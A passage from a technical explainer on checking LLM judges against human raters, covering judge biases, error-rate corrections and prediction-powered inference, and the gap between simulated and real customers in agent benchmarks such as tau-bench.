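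Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement. Like kappa, it corrects for chance, but it also handles several raters and missing labels. The default margin is a tenth of the disagreement among human raters, so the test is stricter when they agree more. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so agreement may fall to 0.56. If human agreement is 0.90, the margin is 0.01, so agreement may fall only to 0.89.

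Omar and colleagues ran the test in simulations where the correct labels were known. With 200 items, 98% of the judges that made fewer errors than the people passed, compared with under 5% of those that made more. With 100 items, 88% of the better judges passed. One of their real datasets, a set of small photographs, also had known answers. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

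They then ran 18 recent models on the 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). When each model could use the best of up to five prompts, the figure rose to 95 (47%), but this is inflated because a weak judge gets several chances to pass on the same items. A developer should choose the prompt on one set of items and run the test on another. Results depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on judging persuasiveness.

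AltRA-Test is also less reliable when human agreement is low. A judge that answers at random starts to pass once human agreement drops below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when it is at least 0.2. This limits the test's use for simulated feedback, because most of their datasets of human preferences between model outputs fell below 0.2. When people barely agree on which answer is better, replacing one of them with a judge can leave agreement no lower, because there was little to begin with.

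### What a pass does not prove

Both tests count every mistake equally, so approving a lethal dose counts the same as picking the worse of two limericks. Passing them therefore doesn't show that the judge's remaining errors are harmless. To find out, someone who knows the subject has to read the items on which the judge and the people disagreed, which might take an afternoon for a sample of 100.

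Comparing an LLM judge with human raters can't detect errors that they share. If the raters miss a false date because the answer is fluent, a judge that makes the same mistake will agree with them and appear reliable.

The result holds only for the group that did the rating, and perhaps not for everyone in it. Omar and colleagues looked at a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, whose raters fell into 13 demographic groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. If the target population differs from the raters, a developer has to test the judge again with people from that population.

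A new task also needs a new check. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, ran 11 models on 20 datasets that already had human ratings, a collection they named JUDGE-BENCH. GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.28 on the datasets with categories, but the average conceals a huge spread. It was 0.84 for choosing the answer that better followed an instruction and −0.24, worse than chance, for one dataset on unsafe conversations. (Some models refused to rate sensitive items, and the researchers filled the gaps with random verdicts. That pulls kappa towards zero but doesn't explain a negative value.)

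The highest score to expect from a judge also differs by dataset, because people agree with each other more on some datasets than on others. On QAGS, which tests whether summaries are faithful to their source, GPT-4o scored 0.72, and a single person scored 0.74 against the combined human verdict. On one set of chat ratings, GPT-4o scored 0.05 and a single person scored 0.58. The models in JUDGE-BENCH are old now, but the AltRA-Test results from 2026 vary just as much from task to task.

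Two patterns in JUDGE-BENCH should worry anyone who plans to use an LLM judge on specialist chatbots. On graded ratings, every model agreed better with non-experts than with experts. Every model also agreed better with people about human-written text than about model-written text, which is mostly what judges have to rate. These comparisons use different datasets, so something other than expertise or authorship may explain part of the gap.

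Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared LLM judges with specialists in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. Dietitians agreed with the LLM judges on 68% of comparisons in their field, and clinical psychologists on 64%. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement. Whether 68% is poor depends on how often two dietitians agree with each other, so agreement between human raters has to be measured first.

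*Judge's Verdict* reports much better results on an easier task. Human raters and 54 LLM judges compared 1,994 answers with the correct ones and scored each as wrong, partly right or right. The human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80. The researchers first dropped every judge whose scores had a correlation below 0.80 with the average human score, which left 36.

Correlation does not measure how harsh a judge is, so the researchers then compared each judge's average kappa with the kappas between pairs of people. Of the 36 judges, 23 fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and four were above that range, which means they agreed with the people more than the people agreed with each other. However, that standard deviation comes from only three pairs of raters, so "human-like" is an imprecise label. These 27 judges make up the top tier, which shrinks to 18 if the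 cut-off is half a standard deviation.

A judge can fail even on a familiar task when the answers change. JUDGE-BENCH includes two versions of LLMBar, a test of which answer follows an instruction better. One version has ordinary answers, and in the other the worse answer is superficially appealing. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.84 on the first to 0.58 on the second, and Mixtral 8x22B's fell from 0.72 to 0.20. Over-optimisation pushes a model towards superficially appealing answers, so a judge that passed when tested on one model may fail on its successor, especially if the successor was trained using that judge.

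### When judges agree with each other but not with people

A measure is reliable if repeated measurements give the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Three judges that all reward headings will agree closely, whatever the text under the headings is like.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, three law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) rated how thoroughly a model had reasoned about cases from the European Court of Human Rights, on a scale of 1 to 5. Agreement was higher among the judges (an alpha of 0.41) than among the students (0.09). Each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average score, between 0.16 and 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges were reliable but not valid, because their ratings were consistent with a pattern shared by models rather than with human judgement.

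That conclusion is too strong, because an average of three people who barely agree is a noisy target. A standard formula estimates how reliable the average of k raters is:

reliability of the average = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With three raters and an alpha of 0.09, the reliability of their average score is 0.27 / 1.18, or 0.23. A perfect judge's expected correlation with that average is at most the square root of this, about 0.48. GPT-5.5, the best judge, reached 0.33, roughly 70% of that maximum, and Claude Opus 4.7, the weakest, reached 0.16, a third of it. Noise in the human scores therefore explains most of the gap between GPT-5.5's correlation and a perfect one, and a smaller share of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7.

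This calculation is rough and depends heavily on the alpha, which comes from a small sample. If the students' true alpha were 0.20, the maximum would be 0.65, and GPT-5.5 would reach only half of it. The students also gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5. They were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but with so little variation, both the alpha and the correlations were bound to be low.

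The study therefore doesn't show that the judges were wrong about the legal reasoning, but it doesn't justify using them in place of the students either, because the human ratings are too imprecise to check the judges against. Adding more raters would be a poor remedy, since at an alpha of 0.09 it would take about 40 raters for their average rating to reach a reliability of 0.8. It would be cheaper to include some clearly bad answers and define the points on the scale more precisely.

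Agreement between LLM judges is weak evidence. Tang and Qu had three models from different developers vote on the English sentence pairs. Together, the models caught 11% of the doubtful pairs, and two of them each caught more on their own.

### Known biases and how to find them

To find a bias, a developer can change a single feature of an answer that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict moves.

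Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with five judges from 2024 and 2025. He built pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In some, one answer was nearly three times as long as the other but added nothing. In others, the two had the same content but only one had markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share on which it chose the other one:

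| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

**Answer order.** Early judges often favoured whichever answer came first. Soumik found almost no such bias, with scores of 0.04 or less, but he tested for it by showing the judges two identical answers. A judge can easily call those a tie and still be swayed by order when the answers differ. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, reversing two different answers changed some judges' verdicts much more than others'. Order is the easiest bias to control. The developer runs each comparison in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts conflict, which doubles the number of judgements needed.

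**Length.** Three of the five judges favored padded answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly disfavored them. When Soumik shortened one answer so that the longer one was more complete, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A developer can correct for length statistically, as AlpacaEval's length-adjusted scores do. But people like longer answers too, so the sensible target is the length preference in the human subsample, which may not be zero.

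A preference for formatted answers was the largest bias for four of the five judges. Some of this preference may be justified, since formatting can make an answer easier to read. Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is wide. Stripping the formatting from both answers before judging removes the bias, but the judge is then no longer rating what users will see.

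A judge that scores its own model's answers highly may be biased, or its model may simply be better. Human ratings of the same answers can distinguish the two. If the judge scores its own model five points above the human rating and other models two points above, it is favouring its own by three. Recent evidence is mixed. The judges in *MM-JudgeBias* tended to score their own answers higher, whereas Soumik found that judges comparing Gemini's answers with Claude's did not consistently favour their own model family. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a study of prompts for applications, gives the usual advice to use a judge from a different family than the model being tested. This helps with favouritism, but not with mistakes that the families share.

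The same paper warns that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong. To test for this, a developer can plant an error in each of a set of correct answers, rewrite the faulty versions in a more confident tone, and count how often the judge prefers them to the originals. Prompting can't fully fix this bias, because a judge can't mark down an error it doesn't recognize. Giving the judge a correct answer for comparison helps, which is probably a large part of why the judges in *Judge's Verdict* did so well. When no such answer exists, as is often the case for open-ended questions, a person has to check the facts.

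Better prompts help some judges. Soumik combined swapped answer order, a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning, and measured agreement with people on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench. Agreement rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cheaper Flash reached 71%, the highest of any judge. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough that they could be due to chance. Bavaresco and colleagues found no consistent benefit from step-by-step reasoning across their 20 datasets, so a developer who changes the prompt has to check the judge against people again.

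### Using a language model to clean a test set

Developers also use language models to remove test items whose labels look wrong. Tang and Qu studied how this affects the scores of models tested later. They had a language model flag doubtful sentence pairs in English and Quebec French, then tested ten small open models on all the pairs, flagged or not. To isolate the filter's mistakes, they looked at flagged pairs whose labels most people had supported.

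The ten models scored 18.9 points lower on these pairs than on the supported pairs that the filter had accepted. The filter was removing good items that language models in particular find hard. Removing everything it flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random changed nothing. Items that a single person disputed were also harder for the models, but by a smaller margin of about 13.7 points. The researchers committed to their main analysis before scoring any models. The effect also appeared in Dutch, at 13.4 points.

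The order of the ten models hardly changed, with at most two of the 45 pairs swapping places. As with AlpacaFarm's simulated win rates, the ranking was more reliable than the absolute scores. The experiment covers only grammar and models of up to nine billion parameters, but the same effect could occur wherever a filter and the models under test share the same weaknesses. The developer should also draw the human subsample before a language model removes any "unclear" items, because otherwise the raters never see the items on which they would have disagreed with the judge.

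## Correcting a judge's scores with a human subsample

A judge that agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other can still get a model's overall score wrong by several points, and judging more answers doesn't correct this error. Suppose people would approve 72.7% of a model's answers and the judge approves 80%. With 500 judged answers, the judge's figure has a standard error of 1.8 points. With 50,000, the standard error falls to 0.2 points and the 95% interval runs from about 79.6% to 80.4%, but the bias is still 7.3 points.

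*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers can still overstate or understate a model's score by up to 10 points. It might overstate one model's score and understate another's, so the agreement rate alone guarantees the right order only for models more than 20 points apart. A developer can estimate the bias by having people judge a subsample of the answers, then subtract it from the judge's score.

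### Correcting for the judge's error rates

For a judge that marks each answer as good or bad, *sensitivity* is the share of good answers that it approves, and *specificity* is the share of bad answers that it rejects. "Good" here means that people would approve the answer. The judge approves some good answers correctly and some bad ones by mistake, so:

judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

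Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

judged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. Its denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that approves bad answers as often as good ones. A low J shrinks the measured differences between models. If J is 0.55, a true gap of ten points appears as 5.5.

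In this invented example, one judge marks 2,000 answers from each of two models, and people rate another 200 from each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged good | 80% | 78% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Corrected rate | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| Standard error of the corrected rate | 4.4 points | 3.6 points |

For model A, the correction gives (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.73. For model B, it gives 0.48 / 0.65, or about 0.74. The judge approves 40% of A's bad answers but only 30% of B's, perhaps because A's bad answers are more fluent. The correction therefore puts model B slightly ahead, although model A has the higher raw score.

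Either lead could be due to chance. A's raw lead of 2 points has a standard error of 1.3, and B's corrected lead of 1.1 points has a standard error of 5.6 if the samples are independent. If the developer had the judge mark 20,000 answers from each model, A's raw lead would be about five standard errors, but it still wouldn't be evidence that people prefer A.

The standard errors come from a formula that Lee and colleagues give for the variance of the corrected rate:

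variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the judged rate over n answers, θ is the corrected rate, q₀ is specificity and q₁ is sensitivity. People rated m₀ answers as bad and m₁ as good. In model A's subsample, m₀ and m₁ would be about 55 and 145, so the variance is (0.000080 + 0.000327 + 0.000173) / 0.3025 = 0.0019, and its square root is 4.4 percentage points. More than half of the variance comes from estimating specificity, because only about 55 bad answers are available for that estimate. Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot and then collecting more of whichever kind of answer adds most to the uncertainty.

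However, a developer who ignored the judge and averaged the 200 human ratings would get a standard error of 3.1 points, lower than the correction's 4.4. The correction uses the ratings only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out how many of the 200 answers people approved. It makes more sense when the developer already has the error rates from earlier work and can safely reuse them.

### Prediction-powered inference

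*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, uses the same ratings more efficiently. Counting a good answer as 1 and a bad one as 0, the estimate is:

judge's mean on the other answers + mean of (human − judge) on the subsample

Suppose the judge approves 80% of model A's 2,000 answers outside the human subsample. In the subsample of 200, the judge approves 160 answers and people approve 145, so the judge's approval rate is 7.5 percentage points higher on average. Subtracting 7.5 points from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 72.5%.

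In that case the judge doesn't change the estimate, because the human average is also 72.5%. But suppose the judge had approved 164 of the 200 human-rated answers (82%) and 80% of the others. The rated answers were then probably slightly better than the rest by chance, so PPI lowers the estimate to 70.5%.

To find out how much the judge's verdicts are worth, start with how often each combination of verdicts occurs for model A:

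| | Judge: good | Judge: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: good | 69.1% | 3.6% | 72.7% |
| People: bad | 10.9% | 16.4% | 27.3% |
| Total | 80.0% | 20.0% | 100% |

1. A single human rating has a variance of 0.727 × 0.273 = 0.1983. The average of 200 ratings therefore has a variance of 0.1983 / 200 = 0.000992.
2. A single judge verdict has a variance of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. Over 2,000 answers, this contributes 0.16 / 2,000 = 0.000080.
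3. The difference between the two verdicts is +1 on 3.6% of answers, −1 on 10.9% and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.1455 − 0.0727² = 0.1402, which contributes 0.1402 / 200 = 0.000701.
4. The variance of the PPI estimate is 0.000080 + 0.000701 = 0.000781. Human ratings alone would need 0.1983 / 0.000781 = 254 answers to be this precise.

So the 200 human ratings are worth about 254. With a poor judge, PPI can do worse than the human ratings alone, because the differences are noisier than the ratings themselves. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

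human mean on the subsample + λ × (judge's mean on the other answers − judge's mean on the subsample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. Dorner and colleagues give the best λ as the covariance between human and judge verdicts, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's verdicts, where n is the number of human-rated answers and N is the number of other answers. For model A, this is 0.1091 / (1.1 × 0.16) = 0.62. With this weight, the variance of the estimate falls to 0.000654, so the 200 human ratings combined with the judge's verdicts give about the same precision as 303 human ratings alone.

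*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a sample-size formula that confirms the figure. The formula depends on ρ², the squared correlation between human and judge verdicts, which for model A is 0.1091² / (0.1983 × 0.16) = 0.375. The 2,200 answers include ten unrated ones for every rated one, so the effective number of ratings is 2,200 / (1 + 10 × (1 − 0.375)) = 303.

### Why a weak judge can at most halve the human ratings

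Even with unlimited judge verdicts, a set of human ratings is worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many ratings used alone. For model A, that factor is 1.6, so 200 ratings are worth at most 320. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass/fail scores, no unbiased method can beat PPI with the best weight if people rate a random sample and the method uses only their ratings and the judge's verdicts.

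The paper's main result applies when the judge agrees with people on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the model gives good answers. In that case, ρ² is at most 0.5. Adding the judge's scores to a set of human ratings can then give an estimate at most as precise as twice as many human ratings would give alone, so the developer can reduce the number of human ratings it needs by at most half.

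Under this condition, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model gives bad answers. Both totals include the bad answers that the judge approves. The judge's remaining mistakes are the good answers it rejects, and the remaining bad answers are the ones it correctly rejects. The judge must therefore reject at least as many good answers as bad ones, so at least half of its rejections are wrong.

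If ten of 100 answers are bad, the most useful judge that meets the condition rejects 20, including all ten bad ones. The 80 it approves are all good, and each of the 20 it rejects has an even chance of being bad. The variance of a human verdict is 0.09 without the judge and 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 once the judge's verdict is known, a reduction by a factor of 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8. As bad answers become rarer, this factor approaches a limit of two.

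Most judges do worse than this. The judge in the earlier pharmacist example agreed with the pharmacist on 90% of answers, and the pharmacist accepted 90% of them, so the judge meets the condition exactly. But it caught only two of the ten bad answers, so ρ² is about 0.07. Even with unlimited extra verdicts from the judge, the pharmacist's 100 ratings would be worth at most 108 ratings without the judge.

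Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible factor on real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. They report that the gain in earlier studies of PPI rarely exceeded 50%.

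The judge models are from 2024 or earlier, but the limit is a theorem, so it also applies to newer models whenever its condition holds. A company testing its strongest model often has no better model to use as the judge, so it still needs at least half as many human ratings as it would without a judge. Relying on the judge's raw scores is particularly risky in this case. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right. The more accurate models disagree with the judge more often, so the judge ranks the models in reverse order of accuracy.

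The limit is higher when judging an answer is much easier than producing it, such as when the judge is given the correct answer. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum rises from two to four. The actual limit can be lower. For example, Model A's judge makes 53% as many mistakes as Model A, which would allow a factor of up to 3.75, but its limit is 1.6.

### How many human ratings to collect

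Kim uses two-stage sampling to estimate human ratings with help from the judge's cheaper ones. The judge first rates every answer. The developer then selects some answers at random for people to rate, and records each answer's chance of selection. To form the estimate, the developer predicts a human rating for every answer and corrects the predictions using the ratings people gave. Because the developer set the selection chances, the estimate is valid even if the predictions are poor. When every answer has the same chance of selection, this method is essentially PPI with the best weight.

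To plan a study, the developer first works out n*, the number of ratings that people would have to give without a judge. With N answers in total, and a squared correlation of R² between the human ratings and the judge's in a pilot, Kim's formula gives the number of human ratings as:

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

This table applies the formula to a model whose true approval rate is about 73%, with 10,000 judged answers:

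| Margin of error (95%) | People only | With model A's judge (R² = 0.375) | With a better judge (R² = 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 305 | 193 | 94 |
| ±3 points | 847 | 547 | 270 |
| ±2 points | 1,905 | 1,283 | 660 |

For an approval rate near 50%, the people-only figures are about a quarter higher.

Comparing two models takes more ratings. Without a judge, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap between models at around this level requires about 1,200 human ratings of each. For the 1.1-point gap between models A and B, it would take nearly 25,000. Fewer are enough if both models answer the same instructions, since some instructions are easy or hard for both. Serious errors need a separate calculation, because they are rare. If people check 300 answers and find no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. (These figures are for rating outputs. Trials with users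 need their own sample sizes, which a later section covers.)

The weak point in Kim's design is the pilot, which can overestimate R². Suppose a developer wants the precision of 200 human ratings, has 2,000 answers scored by the judge, and finds an R² of 0.70 in the pilot. The formula gives a sample of 65 human ratings. If the true R² is 0.40, those 65 ratings and the judge's scores together give the precision of only about 106 human ratings. The estimate is still unbiased, but its interval is wider than planned. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R².

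A developer can also have people rate more answers of the kinds that the judge handles badly. Kim gives an example with 500 answers where R² is 0.8 and another 500 where it is 0.3. To match the precision of 200 human ratings, the best design needs 94, with 33 from the easier group and 61 from the harder one. Rating the same share of each group would take about 101. This reduction is small, and it was at most 12.9% in Kim's comparisons. A bad split, such as 150 from the easier group and 45 from the harder one, needs more than twice as many ratings as the best design for the same precision.

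### Setting limits on the judge's error rates

With few human ratings, the estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity can be far from the true values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts both to a plausible range. Within those limits, its method finds the combination of true rate and error rates that best explains all the human and judge verdicts.

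The range comes from the human ratings and narrows as they accumulate. If people rated 55 of model A's answers as bad and the judge rejected 33 of those, the default setting would keep specificity between about 0.52 and 0.67. This is a 75% interval, so the true value will lie outside it about one time in four.

In one test, Shen and colleagues estimated how often Alpaca 7B gave unsafe answers, using Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. Their method's mean squared error, which counts both bias and random error, was around 9% lower than that of the best existing methods, roughly the benefit of 10% more human ratings. A version that first sorted the answers by the judge's confidence reduced the error by more than 30% when human ratings were scarce. The judge was much larger than the model it judged, so these results don't show how well the method would work on a company's strongest model.

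Both proposals need human ratings that are correct and representative of the answers under test. Kim's estimate stays unbiased however bad the judge is, though a bad judge makes it less precise. Shen and colleagues instead accept some bias in return for less random error. If the limits on error rates exclude the true rates and stay fixed, the bias remains however many answers the developer adds. The factor-of-two limit applies only to unbiased methods, so it doesn't strictly cover this one. Accepting some bias may be worthwhile when comparing research prototypes. For a release decision, Kim's design is safer because the added precision doesn't justify the bias.

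### How the correction fails

**The subsample isn't random.** Suppose the people rating model A's answers skip the long ones, and the judge catches 80% of the bad short answers but only 60% of bad answers overall. The developer would estimate the specificity at 0.80, and the corrected rate would be (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 80%. The correction would seem to confirm the judge's raw score, which is more than seven points too high. A developer can select some kinds of answer more often, as in Kim's design, but only if the chances of selection are known and the answers are weighted to match. The developer also has to leave out any answers used to choose the judge's prompt.

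**The error rates come from another model.** Reusing error rates lets a developer evaluate a new model without new human ratings, but a judge's error rates often depend on the model it is scoring. Lee and colleagues show that the sensitivity and specificity correction remains valid when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Correcting model A's score with model B's specificity of 0.70 gives 0.50 / 0.65 = 76.9%, which restores the misleading order, with A three points ahead of B.

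Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the size of this error:

bias = [θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] / J

θ is the true rate of the model being corrected, each difference is that model's value minus the borrowed one, and J belongs to the model that supplied the error rates. For model A, this is 0.273 × 0.10 / 0.65 = 4.2 points. A low J makes any mismatch worse.

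Fiedler also found a real case, using multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. Mistral Large judged the reasoning of two models without seeing their final choices. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge approved only 75% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 99% of Qwen's. It also rejected well under half of either model's wrong answers.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
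|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with each model's own ratings | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

Borrowing Qwen's error rates made the comparison much less accurate than the raw one, and the interval did not reveal the problem. With each model's own error rates, the interval reflected the uncertainty but was too wide to be useful, because J for Gemma was only 0.09. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the lead, probably because the one-third of questions used for calibration happened to differ from the rest.

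Measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for each model would have exposed the mismatch in biology, but it isn't always enough. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equal, Fiedler found no clear difference in J, yet the borrowed correction still showed Qwen ahead by 8.9 points. PPI++ with human ratings collected for each model was the most dependable method across the four subjects tested, but it removes the main saving from reuse because every new model needs its own ratings.

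**The human ratings are wrong.** Lee and colleagues assume that people's verdicts are correct, and so does Kim. If model A's raters approve every good answer and also a fifth of the bad ones, a corrected rate of 72.7% means that only 65.9% of the answers are good. More ratings from the same people would only narrow the interval around 72.7%. The developer can have an expert check a random sample of the raters' work, then use the results to correct the raters' scores in the same way as the judge's. Dorner and colleagues point out that the factor-of-two limit then applies to the raters too. If the raters are less accurate than the model, even unlimited ratings from them can reduce the number of expert ratings needed by at most half.

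Disagreement between people can reflect real differences in preference rather than error. If the developer wants to know how many people prefer a model's answers, the ratings of people with unusual taste belong in the result. The raters then have to be a fair sample of the target population, because no correction can supply preferences that the sample doesn't represent.

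## Testing with simulated users instead of people

Unlike an LLM judge, a simulated user writes part of the conversation being tested, so its mistakes change both the agent's behavior and its score.

### How τ-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote 115 customer-service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task comes with instructions for the customer, which the agent never sees. In one, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The instructions add that she is in debt, sad and very brief. The test then runs like this:

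1. A language model playing Mei opens the conversation. It sees its instructions and the messages, but not what the agent does with its tools.
2. The agent, which has a policy document and 15 tools, asks Mei for details, looks up her orders and changes the shop's database.
3. The simulated customer ends the conversation by sending a stop signal.
4. A program compares the final database with the correct one and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. Here the agent passes only if it returned the bottle to the right credit card, changed nothing else, and told Mei both amounts.

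The test doesn't need a judge, because Yao and colleagues worded the instructions so that only one outcome fits both the instructions and the shop's policy. To catch ambiguous wording, they ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected the ones the agent rarely or never completed. They acknowledge that the test can miss policy violations. For example, an agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would break the policy and still pass.

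A simulated customer can also repeat a conversation with no memory of the last attempt, which a person can't do. Yao and colleagues used this to measure consistency. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts was only about 25%. Consistency matters to a company that handles thousands of similar requests, and it would be hard to measure with human testers.

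### Why correcting the score is not enough

A developer can measure a judge model's errors by having people rate the same answers. The developer can't check a simulated customer this way, because the conversation a real customer would have had doesn't exist.

In an example from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a person and GPT-4o both played a customer returning an air purifier. The person typed just a name and ZIP code, ran into an authentication error, gave a user ID and then wasn't sure which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o gave the name and ZIP code in a polite sentence, the agent found the order at once, and they finished in three turns. Only the person's conversation tested whether the agent could recover from a failed login.

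A developer can still correct an average success rate by having people attempt a random sample of the tasks and applying prediction-powered inference to tasks instead of answers. But developers read failed conversations to decide what to fix, and the correction doesn't produce the conversations people would have had on the remaining tasks. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but about a quarter of those with people. With people, the customer alone was at fault 62% of the time, often through a misunderstanding or by doing only part of the task. A team working from the simulated failures would focus on the agent's own errors and might never learn how often customers get confused.

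### What changed when people played the customer

Seshadri and colleagues first kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer:

| Simulated user | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

A team that tested its old agent with Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated customer and its new agent with Sonnet 4.5 could report a nine-point improvement even if the two agents were identical. Each figure averages three runs, and the difference between the top and bottom rows is about three standard errors. The researchers add that a newer model may have seen τ-bench's tasks in training, so they can't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 is better at simulating customers or was just trained on the tasks.

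The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer, again with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose tasks of varying difficulty, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o in both roles and sorted the tasks by how many runs succeeded. They picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, and each person attempted four of these 18 tasks.

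Their main measure is the calibration gap:

calibration gap = Σ wᵢ × |human success rateᵢ − simulated success rateᵢ|

Here i is a difficulty level and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. For US participants the gap was 15.1 points. The vertical bars, which turn every difference into a positive number, matter a great deal, as the two levels with the largest errors show:

| Level | Simulated success | Human success | Human minus simulated |
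|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest tasks | 0% | 30.8% | +30.8 points |
| Moderate tasks | 60% | 39.0% | −21.0 points |
| Average | 30% | 34.9% | +4.9 points |

The simulator underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on the moderate ones. These errors mostly cancel when averaged, leaving a difference of 4.9 points, but their average size is 25.9 points. Errors also mostly cancel across all 18 tasks. Simulated success is 50% by construction, and the agent succeeded with 45.2% of US participants, so a developer who compared only the averages would conclude that the simulator was off by about five points.

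### How much of the gap comes from sorting the tasks

Five runs are too few to sort tasks reliably. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing all five runs (0.8⁵ = 0.33) and landing in the 0% group. If the researchers had run the same simulator on that group again, the agent would have completed some of the tasks. Part of the difference between 0% and 30.8% therefore comes from the small number of runs rather than from testing with people.

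A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. If the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the expected true rate of a task after five runs is:

(number of successes + 1) / 7

For the 0% group, the expected true rate is 14%, so sorting could explain almost half of the 30.8 points. (A spread chosen to fit Yao and colleagues' figures for one attempt and for eight gives 13%.) For the 60% group, the expected true rate is 57%, so sorting explains only about three of the 21 points. Tasks that succeeded in all five runs have an expected true rate of 86%, so sorting would make any simulator look too optimistic about easy tasks.

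Even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like people, sorting alone would produce a calibration gap of roughly seven to nine points over all six levels, about half of the reported 15.1. The rest is probably real, but with only three tasks at each level, the particular tasks chosen could, by chance, have made it larger or smaller.

Another result from Seshadri and colleagues shows how unstable the levels are. When they told the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the 18 tasks, 11 changed level. They take this as evidence that difficulty depends on the wording of the prompt, but under the same assumption of an even spread, about 11 tasks would have changed level if they had rerun them with the original prompt.

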